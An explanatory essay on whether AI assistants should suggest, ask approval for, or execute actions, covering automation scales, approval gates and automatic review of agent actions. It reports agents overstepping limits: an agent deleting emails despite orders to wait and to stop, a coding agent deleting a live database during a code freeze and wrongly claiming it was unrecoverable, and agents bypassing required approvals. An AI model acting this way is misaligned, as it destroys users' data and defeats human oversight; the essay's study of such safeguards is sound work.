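# When AI Assistants Should Suggest and When They Should Act: Effects on User Control, Understanding and Errors

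## The ways an assistant can help, from summary to action

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and helps a person with a task. Early chatbots mostly answered in text. Many assistants now also run commands, edit files, browse the web and send email, so designers must decide, for each kind of step, whether the assistant should do it, offer to do it or leave it to the user. This choice affects how much control users have over the result, what they learn from the work and which mistakes go uncaught. Engineers debated this division of labour decades before language models existed.

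### One request, four kinds of help

Suppose a user types "my disk is full" to an assistant on a laptop. Three folders take up most of the space: 90 gigabytes of videos, 40 gigabytes of cache (files that programs keep to save time and can rebuild) and a 30-gigabyte backup of an old phone. The user no longer has the phone, and the backup holds the only copy of some photos. The user vaguely remembers this, but the assistant couldn't learn it from anything on the disk.

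An assistant that *informs* only lists the largest folders and their sizes. The user works out what to delete and how.

An assistant that *guides* tells the user what to do and lets the user do it. It might explain that the cache is safe to delete, and that `rm -r` deletes a folder and everything in it without moving them to the trash. It then gives the command `rm -r ~/.cache`, where `~` stands for the user's home folder. The user types the command into the terminal, the text window for running commands.

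An assistant that *proposes for approval* prepares an action, such as the command `rm -r ~/.cache ~/Backups/old-phone`, and shows it to the user with the options yes and no. It runs the command only if the user chooses yes. A request to allow or refuse one action before it runs is called an approval prompt.

If the assistant *executes*, it deletes both folders without asking and then reports that 70 gigabytes are free. The user never asked it to delete anything, let alone the backup. The deletion is therefore plausibly overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for, and would be even if the photos had copies elsewhere.

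Product makers use "suggest" for both guiding and proposing for approval, though only guiding makes the person carry out the step. The command-line version of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, had a command named `suggest`. GitHub told users that, by default, the menu option "Execute command" only copied the command to the clipboard, for them to paste and run. In March 2024 GitHub added an optional shortcut that let the program run the command after the user picked the same option and confirmed once more. An early version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a default mode called "Suggest" that required approval for every file change and almost every command. A finding that people like or trust "suggestions" could therefore concern either design. Pasting a ready-made command also takes hardly more thought than approving one, and the user may learn about as little from it.

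### How an agent acts

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a shell (the program that runs typed commands). A coding agent is built for software work, but it can also clean up a disk. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. For the full disk, this means measuring the folders, deleting some and checking the free space again.

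The language model inside an agent cannot delete anything by itself. It makes a tool call, which Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes as a structured call that the developer's application or Anthropic's servers then run. In the cycle Anthropic describes for developers, the application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, and the model replies with a tool call. The application runs the call and sends back the result with the conversation so far. The model can then make another call, and the cycle continues until it gives a final answer or stops for another reason.

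Calling a tool and running the call are separate steps, so a designer can add a check between them. An approval prompt lets a person decide whether the action may run, while automatic review leaves that decision to a second model or a rule. The designer can also let the action run without a check. The same model with the same tools can therefore give any of the four kinds of help.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes several modes for Claude Code, as of September 2026. In Manual mode, the agent reads files freely but asks before most edits, shell commands and network use, so it could look through the user's folders without asking but would need approval to run `rm`. In a mode for accepting edits, it can delete files inside the working folder without a prompt but still has to ask before deleting files elsewhere. Plan mode uses plan approval, in which the user accepts, changes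 or rejects the whole list of intended steps before work starts. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions and by default blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, which should include the phone backup. Most of Anthropic's subscription plans usually start in auto mode, while its Enterprise plan usually starts in Manual.

Codex requires approval for a slightly different set of actions. Its Auto setting, as OpenAI described it in March 2026, lets the agent edit files and run commands in the working folder. The agent must ask before it edits files outside that folder or runs a command that needs the network, and calls to outside apps always need approval if they are labeled "destructive". In both products, a single session can mix several kinds of help depending on the action, so it makes more sense to choose the kind of help for each action, such as a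 deletion, than for the assistant as a whole.

### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Most later writers use the version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table paraphrases that version and applies it to the disk.

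| Level | What the computer does | With the full disk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The user hunts for large folders alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists everything the user could delete |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Picks out the cache and the backup |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Recommends deleting the cache |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Deletes the cache after a yes |
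| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Deletes the cache after 30 seconds unless the user objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Deletes the cache and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Deletes the cache and reports it if the user asks |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person | Deletes the cache and may or may not report it |
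| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Deletes what it likes, with no way to object |

The line between guiding and proposing for approval falls between level 4, where the person still has to act, and level 5, where the person only has to agree. Informing has no level of its own. Level 1 offers no help and level 2 already offers courses of action, so an assistant that measures every folder but recommends nothing falls between them.

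Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. When an assistant helps free up space on a laptop, the stages are measuring the folders, working out which of them hold files that programs can rebuild, choosing what to delete, and deleting it. An informing assistant automates the measuring and perhaps some of the analysis. A guiding assistant automates everything up to the choice. A proposing assistant also deletes the files, but only if the user approves, while an executing assistant deletes them without asking for approval.

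The three researchers' main criterion for how far to automate each stage was the effect on human performance. Secondary criteria included the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can add coordination work. The user who approves `rm -r` is now reviewing commands instead of managing files, which takes a different skill. The consequences of an error also differ sharply between stages, since a wrong folder size wastes a minute but a wrong deletion loses the photos.

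In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) objects to a single scale from human control to computer control because it forces designers to give up one for the other. He thinks even the four stages imply that full automation is the goal. He also notes that Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Shneiderman instead treats human control and automation as two separate dimensions. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, because a crash leaves no time for a decision. Playing the piano is high on control and low on automation, which is what the pianist wants. A surgical robot that lets a surgeon make finer cuts is high on both, and Shneiderman thinks designers should usually aim for this combination.

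In the disk example, an assistant could move the cache and the backup to a holding folder, list what it moved and restore anything with one click. It would act without asking, as at level 7, yet arguably leave the user more control than a yes-or-no question about a command the user cannot read. This frees no space until someone empties the holding folder, so the hard decision is only postponed. Shneiderman's argument is most convincing when people can undo the action. After `rm -r` has run, a user without another copy may be unable to recover the files, so the trade-off between automation and control returns for such steps.

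### Five roles for the user

A more recent scheme is based on the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from capability, which is how well the agent performs, and from agency, which is the capacity to form and carry out an intention and depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and much autonomy. To show that autonomy can vary separately, the paper uses the example of a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same, and only the user's role changes, across five roles. These roles also apply to the disk example.

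As an *operator*, the user makes the plan and calls on the agent when needed. For example, the user opens the storage settings and asks the agent what a cache is, and the agent answers. The agent may offer an action, but it runs nothing until the user approves.

As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent. For example, the agent clears the cache while the user sorts the videos. The user can edit the plan or take over the agent's part at any time.

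A user acting as a *consultant* advises an agent that now does the planning and most of the work. The agent might ask whether the disk holds anything irreplaceable, which would prompt the user to mention the photos. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over.

The agent contacts an *approver* only when it cannot continue because it has hit a failure it cannot resolve, lacks a password or needs approval for a consequential action. It shows the approver its plan but does not ask for comments.

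An *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

The word "approver" can be confusing. In this scheme, a user who must say yes to every action the assistant offers is an "operator", at the lowest level of autonomy, while an "approver" is one level below the top. An assistant can therefore ask for approval near either end of the scale, and the two cases differ mostly in who does the planning. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that approvers may rubber-stamp requests and that the agent may not reliably identify which actions are consequential. The same command can delete a cache or the last copy of someone's photos. They also point out that if an agent can earn money by itself after one simple approval, its risks are close to those of an agent that needs no approval.

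Their proposal for measuring autonomy is less convincing. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The amount of involvement it needed determines its autonomy level. But a weak agent will need more help than a strong one even if both have the same design, so the result depends on capability, which the definition had set aside.

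### What the designs change

Seven outcomes matter for comparing these designs, and the first two are easy to confuse. Felt control is how much people believe they steer the result, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Exercised control is what people's decisions actually changed, through edits, refusals and reversals. A user who answers yes to ten prompts without reading them may feel fully in control without having changed anything.

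Comprehension is how well a person can explain and predict how the work they just produced with the assistant behaves. After a disk cleanup, for example, a user who understands the work can say what was deleted and predict that the cache will fill up again. Independent performance is what the person can do without the assistant, such as clearing a full disk on an older laptop when there is nobody to ask.

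Errors made and errors caught need separate counts. Errors made are the wrong steps that the person or the assistant takes or proposes, and errors caught are those that someone notices in time to stop or repair. A design with ten errors made and eight caught lets two through, while one with four made and one caught lets three through, even though it produces fewer errors. Time, the last outcome, should include checking and repair as well as the minutes until the assistant reports success.

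A design can improve one of these and worsen another. Guiding the user through `rm -r ~/.cache` takes longer than running it for them and allows typing errors, such as a stray space after the slash, which would make the command delete the entire home folder. But it may also be the only approach that teaches the user to clear a disk. Proposing the command removes the typing error and gives the user a chance to spot the backup in the path. Whether they do depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Splitting the cleanup into fifty prompts gives the user more chances to refuse and may increase their sense of control, but it also risks approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people must answer many similar prompts.

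Executing the cleanup is fastest, but the assistant may delete photos the user wants. Informing leaves the choice with the user, the only person who might remember the photos, but a novice may read the list of files and still not free any space. An assistant could also walk the user through the first cleanup, give only a hint at the second and wait for a question at the third. This is a form of fading, the planned reduction of help as a person shows they can manage without it. It makes the early cleanups slower and is worthwhile only if the disk fills up again.

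## The case for proposing actions and letting the person decide

An approval prompt would give the owner of the full disk one chance to notice the phone backup before `rm -r` deleted it. Few people want a prompt before every step. The usual position is that software should hold each action that matters until a person has decided on it. Much of the reasoning behind this position is older than language models.

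### Shneiderman against Maes

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes, director of the Software Agents Group at MIT's Media Laboratory, at two user interface conferences (excerpted in Shneiderman and Maes, 1997, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*). Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at objects on the screen and act on them in small, fast, reversible steps. They see the result of each step within a tenth of a second. In one of his demonstrations, users dragged sliders to narrow down about 1,500 films plotted by year and popularity.

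Ben Shneiderman wanted people to understand the display and predict what their actions would do, because they would then accept responsibility for the result. He favoured more automation as long as it preserved users' "responsibility, responsibility, responsibility". He worried that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" encouraged people to hold the computer responsible for failures that, in his view, programmers or operators cause.

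A comment Shneiderman added to the published debate shows how easily several parties can share responsibility for one error. A colleague had photographed the event with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, but almost all the pictures were unusable because the camera focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for giving poor instructions, the colleague as the direct user, and perhaps the manufacturer, whose design gave too little feedback.

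Maes replied that people had more information and more tasks than they could handle, so they had to delegate. She said, for example, that she would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for fixing the engine. One of her group's agents sold second-hand goods. The owner of a U2 album could tell it to ask for $12, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months, and the agent then negotiated alone. Maes accepted losing control over details if the job turned out well enough and saved her time. But she also held that users must never feel out of control, must understand what the agent does and must be able to bypass it.

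When an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, Maes answered that she had deliberately chosen tasks in which errors do little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Her answer supports the case for approval, since an agent with access to a shell or an inbox can make harmful errors. But the debate supports approval prompts less directly than it might seem, because Shneiderman wanted users to do the work themselves through a good display, as people do when they choose a folder and drag it to the trash. A user who approves `rm -r` has only agreed to a choice the assistant made.

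### The argument against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to agents built on language models. It ranks systems by how much the model determines. At the lowest level, a program only prints the model's output. Higher up, the model picks which tool to call, and higher still, which steps to take and when to stop. A fully autonomous agent, at the top level, can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance.

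The paper examines how the levels on this scale affect values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and concludes that "the more control a user cedes, the more risks arise". It gives the example of a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. Mitchell and colleagues want people to remain able to say "no" in such moments.

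The paper bases this on earlier research, product descriptions and news reports, and does not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. It recommends semi-autonomous systems with reliable overrides and clear boundaries, which is less strict than requiring approval for every action. It also warns that steps which look safe individually can combine into something harmful, so a user who sees them one at a time could approve them all and still get the bad result.

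### Four reasons to ask

The reasons for asking first differ in which actions they cover, so it helps to keep them apart.

*Only the user knows what they meant.* *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly documented failures in interactions between people and AI agents. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen for about $31 and charged the journalist's card. More searching would not have told the agent whether the journalist wanted a purchase or just a price. In 261 of the 695 incidents, the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated, and in 91 of those it was working with high autonomy. These figures count reported incidents, so they don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. Better models will guess intentions correctly more often,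 which weakens this argument for routine requests. The argument remains strong when a task depends on facts that only the user remembers, such as what is on an old phone.

*Some actions cannot be undone.* In another of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, Google's coding agent Antigravity was supposed to clear one project's cache but deleted an entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and recovery largely failed. The average time saved by an approval prompt is roughly the chance that the action is wrong, times the chance that the user notices, times the time needed to fix the error. If one deletion in 200 is wrong, the user notices half of the wrong ones, and a wrong deletion takes ten hours to fix, each prompt saves 90 seconds on average, much more than the ten seconds it might take to answer. If the user could undo the deletion in a minute, the prompt would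 save only 0.15 seconds, much less than the interruption takes.

*The person who answers for the result should authorise it.* This was Shneiderman's main concern, and it has become more pressing as companies deploy agents. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, uses the phrase "accountability laundering" for companies that blame an outcome on the algorithm (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). An approval leaves a record of who agreed to what. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon required two people to approve production changes, but its agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and bypassed that step. Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

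Approval can also shift blame unfairly, because a company could blame a user for approving a command that the user had no way to understand. Crawford demands transparency and an audit of the whole chain of agent actions, which would show who approved the command and what each party knew.

*A visible proposal exposes a misunderstanding early.* A user of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, asked it to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing. A folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. If the agent had listed the folders first, the user could have refused and also corrected the aim ("keep anything with photos in it"), which would have improved every later step. A draft or a plan can have the same benefit. But the user has to be able to understand the proposal, and Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve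 Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that the technical names of tools often do not convey consequences such as spending or deletion.

None of these arguments shows that a person who sees a bad proposal will reject it. In Yan's own experiment, users approved many actions that went beyond their request. Wang and colleagues add that an approval checkpoint would miss some of the failures they collected. All 12 of their failure types also occurred when the user was involved in each of the system's contributions.

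### How an approval gate works

An approval gate is the software that enforces an approval prompt. With the full disk, it would work like this:

1. The model produces a tool call to run `rm -r ~/.cache ~/Backups/old-phone`. Nothing on the disk has changed yet.
2. Software outside the model receives the call and checks it against its rules. One rule might let through commands that only read files and hold any command that deletes them.
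3. The software holds the call and shows it to the user.
4. The user allows or refuses the call. Some gates also let the user edit it, for example to remove the backup from the command.
5. If the user allows the call, the software runs it and sends the result to the model. If the user refuses, the software runs nothing and sends back a refusal. The model can then propose something else or stop.

Yan built a program that sits between an agent and outside services connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking the two. The program forwards each tool call, blocks it or asks the user, depending on rules about consequences such as deleting things or spending money. If several rules apply, it follows the strictest. If no rule applies, or it can't determine what a tool does, it asks the user.

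An approval gate can only stop calls that pass through it, and it can misjudge them. Yan's program uses a language model to label each tool from its name, description and accepted inputs. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, including some chosen for their ambiguity, the labels matched people's judgment of the tool's main action 90 percent of the time. If the program labels a dangerous tool as harmless, a call may run without a prompt. The program also ignores the details of each call, so it would treat deleting a cache the same as deleting a backup.

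Users can try to get the same protection by telling the model to ask before it deletes anything. The model will often comply, but the instruction depends on the same model whose mistakes it is supposed to catch. If the model produces the deletion call anyway and there is no gate, the software runs it.

### Two agents that did not wait

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting messages anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters. The agent kept running commands, including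 one with a comment about trashing everything before February 15 that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she had to kill all the processes on the machine.

Yue explained that the instruction to wait had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a shorter version so that the model can continue. The shorter version left out the instruction. Ahmed reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". That seems a little harsh, since the successful test gave no sign that the agent would lose the instruction when working on a larger inbox.

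An approval gate would have kept working, because compaction shortens the text the model reads, not the settings of the surrounding software. Each approval would still have needed to cover a sensible number of deletions. Another comment in the screenshot describes a loop that continues until everything old is gone, and a single yes to that loop could have approved thousands of deletions. The stop messages failed for much the same reason as the original instruction, because they were also text for the model to act on. A stop button has to halt the software that runs the tool calls.

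The other well-known case is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records on executives and nearly as many on companies. SaaStr's account, which gives the customer's side, says Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit had no means of enforcing a freeze, so the warnings were only instructions. The app also used the same database for testing and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised.

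The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025). A model that is wrong about what can be undone may also describe a proposed action wrongly. An approval prompt should therefore show the command itself and, where possible, effects calculated by ordinary software, such as the number of live records the command would delete.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate test and live databases automatically, improve its recovery tools and add a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze. Replit's documentation now says that, for most apps, the agent can view live data through a read-only copy. The company dealt with the worst risk mainly by removing the agent's ability to change live data, a protection that doesn't depend on anyone reading an approval prompt.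 After more than 100 hours on the project, Lemkin might well have approved one more database command.

Both cases are good evidence that people should not rely on instructions alone. They are weaker evidence for requiring approval, since other limits outside the model could also have prevented the damage. In SaaStr's view, separate databases would have kept the agent away from the live data and prevented the deletion.

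### How often builders add an approval step

People who build their own automations rarely include such a step. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) analysed 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform on which users connect apps and language models by arranging blocks in a diagram. They traced the paths from each language model to outside actions, such as sending an email or updating a database, and checked which steps came in between.

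| What stands between the model and an outside action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic steps, such as a condition or a format check | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| A person's approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| No path to an outside action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable language model step | 372 | 6.20% |

Tang and colleagues found human approval in about 4 percent of the 4,268 templates in which the model's output can lead to an outside action. This figure may overstate the protection, because they counted a template as human-approved if any one of its paths had an approval step. But they may also have missed less obvious designs, because they required explicit signs of approval, such as the phrase "wait for approval".

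They did not count templates that stop at a draft separately. The nearest figure is the 22.71 percent of templates with no path to an outside action, which also includes those that only summarise or transform text. One template they describe checks a Gmail account every 15 minutes, sorts new messages and saves a suggested reply in each thread as a draft, so the user still has to send it. The draft works like an approval gate with no time limit, and the user can rewrite the reply before sending it.

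Another template has a fuller approval gate. A language model improves a submitted text, and the workflow asks a person to approve it through Slack or email. If the person approves, the workflow publishes the text. A rejection leads to a separate step. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a manager, since it could otherwise hold up the work indefinitely.

The study shows that someone who copies a public template will usually have to add the approval step themselves. These low figures do not show that approval is useless, or even that builders think so. Public templates are often demonstrations, and builders may leave out safeguards that a company would add. Many outside actions, such as adding a row to one's own spreadsheet, are also easy to reverse.

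### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act classes AI used in hiring and credit scoring as high-risk, along with AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, so a yes button that people press out of habit would probably not be enough.

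Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where, with some exceptions, the organisation using the system may act on a match only after at least two people have separately confirmed it. Article 14 would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not an assistant that cleans up a laptop.

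## The case for acting first, with automatic checks in place of approval

An assistant can act without asking its user and still have its actions checked. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon each added automatic review by a second model to their coding agents. When Claude Code's auto mode launched in March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called it a "middle path" between asking about every change and skipping all checks. In August Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans, and in late October it began extending that default to most Claude apps. By November, Claude Code sessions in the terminal usually started in auto mode on every plan.

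### Why prompts can leave people with less protection

The argument for automatic review starts from users' limited attention. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) describe asking Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a failing test. It stopped for approval before running the tests, before editing the source file and before running the tests again. Each prompt made sense, but they accumulated on long tasks, and many users turned on `trust-all-tools`, a setting that removes all the prompts.

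In one week, the command-line version of Kiro asked for permission before 15.8 percent of its tool calls, and users approved 97.1 percent of the requests. Users therefore refused about one in every 220 tool calls. In the same week, 13.4 percent of sessions started with `trust-all-tools` on.

Claude Code users behaved similarly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approved 97 percent of prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had created a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any command that starts with `python`. A Python program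 can delete files or start other programs, so this rule permits almost as much as allowing any shell command.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found the same `python` rule among a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI. One person's settings always allowed the agent to start another copy of itself with the checks off. These users worked at an AI company, so ignorance of the risks probably doesn't fully explain their settings.

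If approval prompts tire users into switching off all protection, an imperfect automatic check is better than the prompts. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks, and the automatic reviewer has since blocked something in about 10 percent of their sessions. Anthropic also reports that, at businesses that adopted auto mode, the people who use it submit about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes). Some of that difference may be because the keenest users switched first.

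This argument supports offering automatic review more than making it the default. Claude Code keeps any starting mode that users have already set, and at most asks them once whether to switch. People who chose to bypass all checks therefore stay unprotected unless they accept, while the new default mostly switches people who were still answering prompts to automatic review. The change may stop some of these users from turning to the bypass later, but Anthropic also has to show that their answers to prompts caught few problems. Its main evidence is an experiment in which most of 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command.

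### How automatic review works

Suppose the agent with the full disk is running in auto mode and produces the call `rm -r ~/.cache ~/Backups/old-phone`. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design, and the company's documentation gives the rules as of November 2026. In outline, they work like this:

1. The software applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It suspends very broad permissions such as the `python` rule, because otherwise the riskiest commands would skip the review.
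2. If no rule applies, the software lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder, with a few exceptions such as settings files. Users can inspect these edits afterwards if they keep earlier versions of their files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewing model, including most shell commands and network access. The model receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the results of its commands.
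4. The reviewing model compares the action with a list of things to block, a list of exceptions and what the user asked for.
5. If the model allows the action, the software runs it. If not, the agent receives the reason, with an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the waiting action, automatic review resumes.

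Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When the company included both the explanations and the results of commands, the reviewer did worse on a test of actions that went beyond the request. Without this information, though, the reviewer can't always tell where the agent got a detail. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

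In the disk example, the reviewer would receive the message "my disk is full" and the command, but not the list of folders. Its default block on permanently destroying older files should stop the command, and the user did not ask for a deletion. Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat even "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to act. The reviewer doesn't need information about the photos, because the user never mentioned the backup. The agent might then ask the user what to delete.

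If the user's answer named both folders and asked the assistant to delete them, the reviewer would probably allow the command and the photos would be deleted. Automatic review protects users much better from actions they did not ask for than from requests they will regret.

The default blocks also cover changes to live systems, mass deletion in cloud storage and granting access rights. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked this because the role went far beyond the request.

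Users can add limits in conversation, such as "don't push" (don't upload code to the shared repository). The reviewer rereads the conversation at every check and blocks matching actions until the user lifts the limit. But Anthropic warns that the message can be lost in compaction, when older parts of a long conversation are replaced with a summary. OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait this way. Users who need a guarantee have to write a rule that the software enforces.

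Some deletions never reach the reviewing model. If the software recognises a command that would delete the whole home folder, as a stray space in `rm -r ~/.cache` could, it asks the user and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. This default is safer for an agent working while its user is away than level 6 of the ten-level scale, where the system acts unless the user objects in time.

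Kiro's "Approve for me", which Amazon launched in November 2026, is off by default. It applies the user's rules first, and these settled about 70 percent of actions during a week of use inside Amazon. A model reviews the remaining actions and can approve them, block them or refer them to the user. It handled roughly 97 percent of the actions it reviewed without the user, referred about 2 percent and blocked under 1 percent. After three steps in a row with a blocked action, Kiro goes back to prompting the user for approval and shows the reason. Referring actions to the user saves the user's attention for cases in which the model lacks a fact, provided that the model correctly identifies those cases.

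Codex relies more on a sandbox, where the operating system limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. OpenAI's automatic review applies only to actions that need access outside it. In an illustration based on OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer refused seven. The agent found a safer way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

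### Checks that learn from earlier decisions

Another approach is to predict how a particular user would answer a permission request. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data an imagined assistant could share with which tools. A language model then predicted each person's further answers from their earlier ones, some facts about them and the choices of people with similar preferences. Its predictions were right 85.1 percent of the time. Its most confident predictions were right 94.4 percent of the time, but they covered only about a quarter of the requests, so the user would still have to decide the rest.

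These figures are less impressive given that people allowed 69 percent of the requests in the test data, so a program that approved every request would have been right 69 percent of the time. Without any of the user's past decisions, the model was right only 66.9 percent of the time. Adding decisions from just one to four earlier requests to the assistant raised this by 10.8 points. Even with the full history, the model would have shared data in about 15 percent of the cases where the person had said never to share it.

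*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a coding agent. Hedwig scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security and how often the developer refused similar changes. It runs the highest-scoring actions silently, runs middle-scoring ones but lists them for later review, and asks the developer before running the rest. Each of the developer's decisions adjusts the scoring. Absolute prohibitions are separate, so no number of approvals can weaken a ban on editing a live system's settings.

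The researchers tested Hedwig on the decisions of invented developers. After training on a cautious developer's decisions, Hedwig requested checks on 6 of 11 actions, including all four that a judging model marked as needing one. After training on a permissive developer's decisions, it still requested checks on four actions, although the judging model marked none as needing one. With one run per condition and no real users, the test shows only that the mechanism can adapt.

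A program that learns from approvals may treat a habit as a preference, and more data may not fix this. If a user approved fifty commands without reading them, the program may ask even less often. Wu, Yang and colleagues avoided this problem because their participants gave considered answers in a study rather than quick clicks in the middle of a task. Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might help, but it does not yet consider whether a change can be undone. Approving forty cache deletions doesn't show that a user would approve deleting a phone backup, so such a system should probably keep asking about permanent deletions.

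### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Anthropic suggests that such a high approval rate means many users click without reading. That may well be true, but the rate alone isn't enough to establish it, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that five of 1,000 proposed actions would do damage, and that two users each approve 97 percent of the actions. One reads every prompt and refuses the five damaging actions, plus 25 that are harmless but unwanted. The other refuses 30 at random and most likely approves all five damaging ones.

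A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because automatic reviewers approve at least as often as people do. OpenAI's reviewer allows about 99 percent of the requests it receives, and Kiro's allows about 97 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that most approval prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It adds that users reject proposed plans far more often than single actions, so they do not approve everything.

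The approval rate shows that most prompts did not change what the assistant did, which supports the complaint that they waste time. To find out whether users are careless, researchers have to measure the share of harmful actions that users refuse.

People who stop approving actions may also supervise in another way. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

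Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving actions in advance and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore advises governments to focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. Anthropic sells the agent and so benefits from this advice, but the advice fits the data reasonably well.

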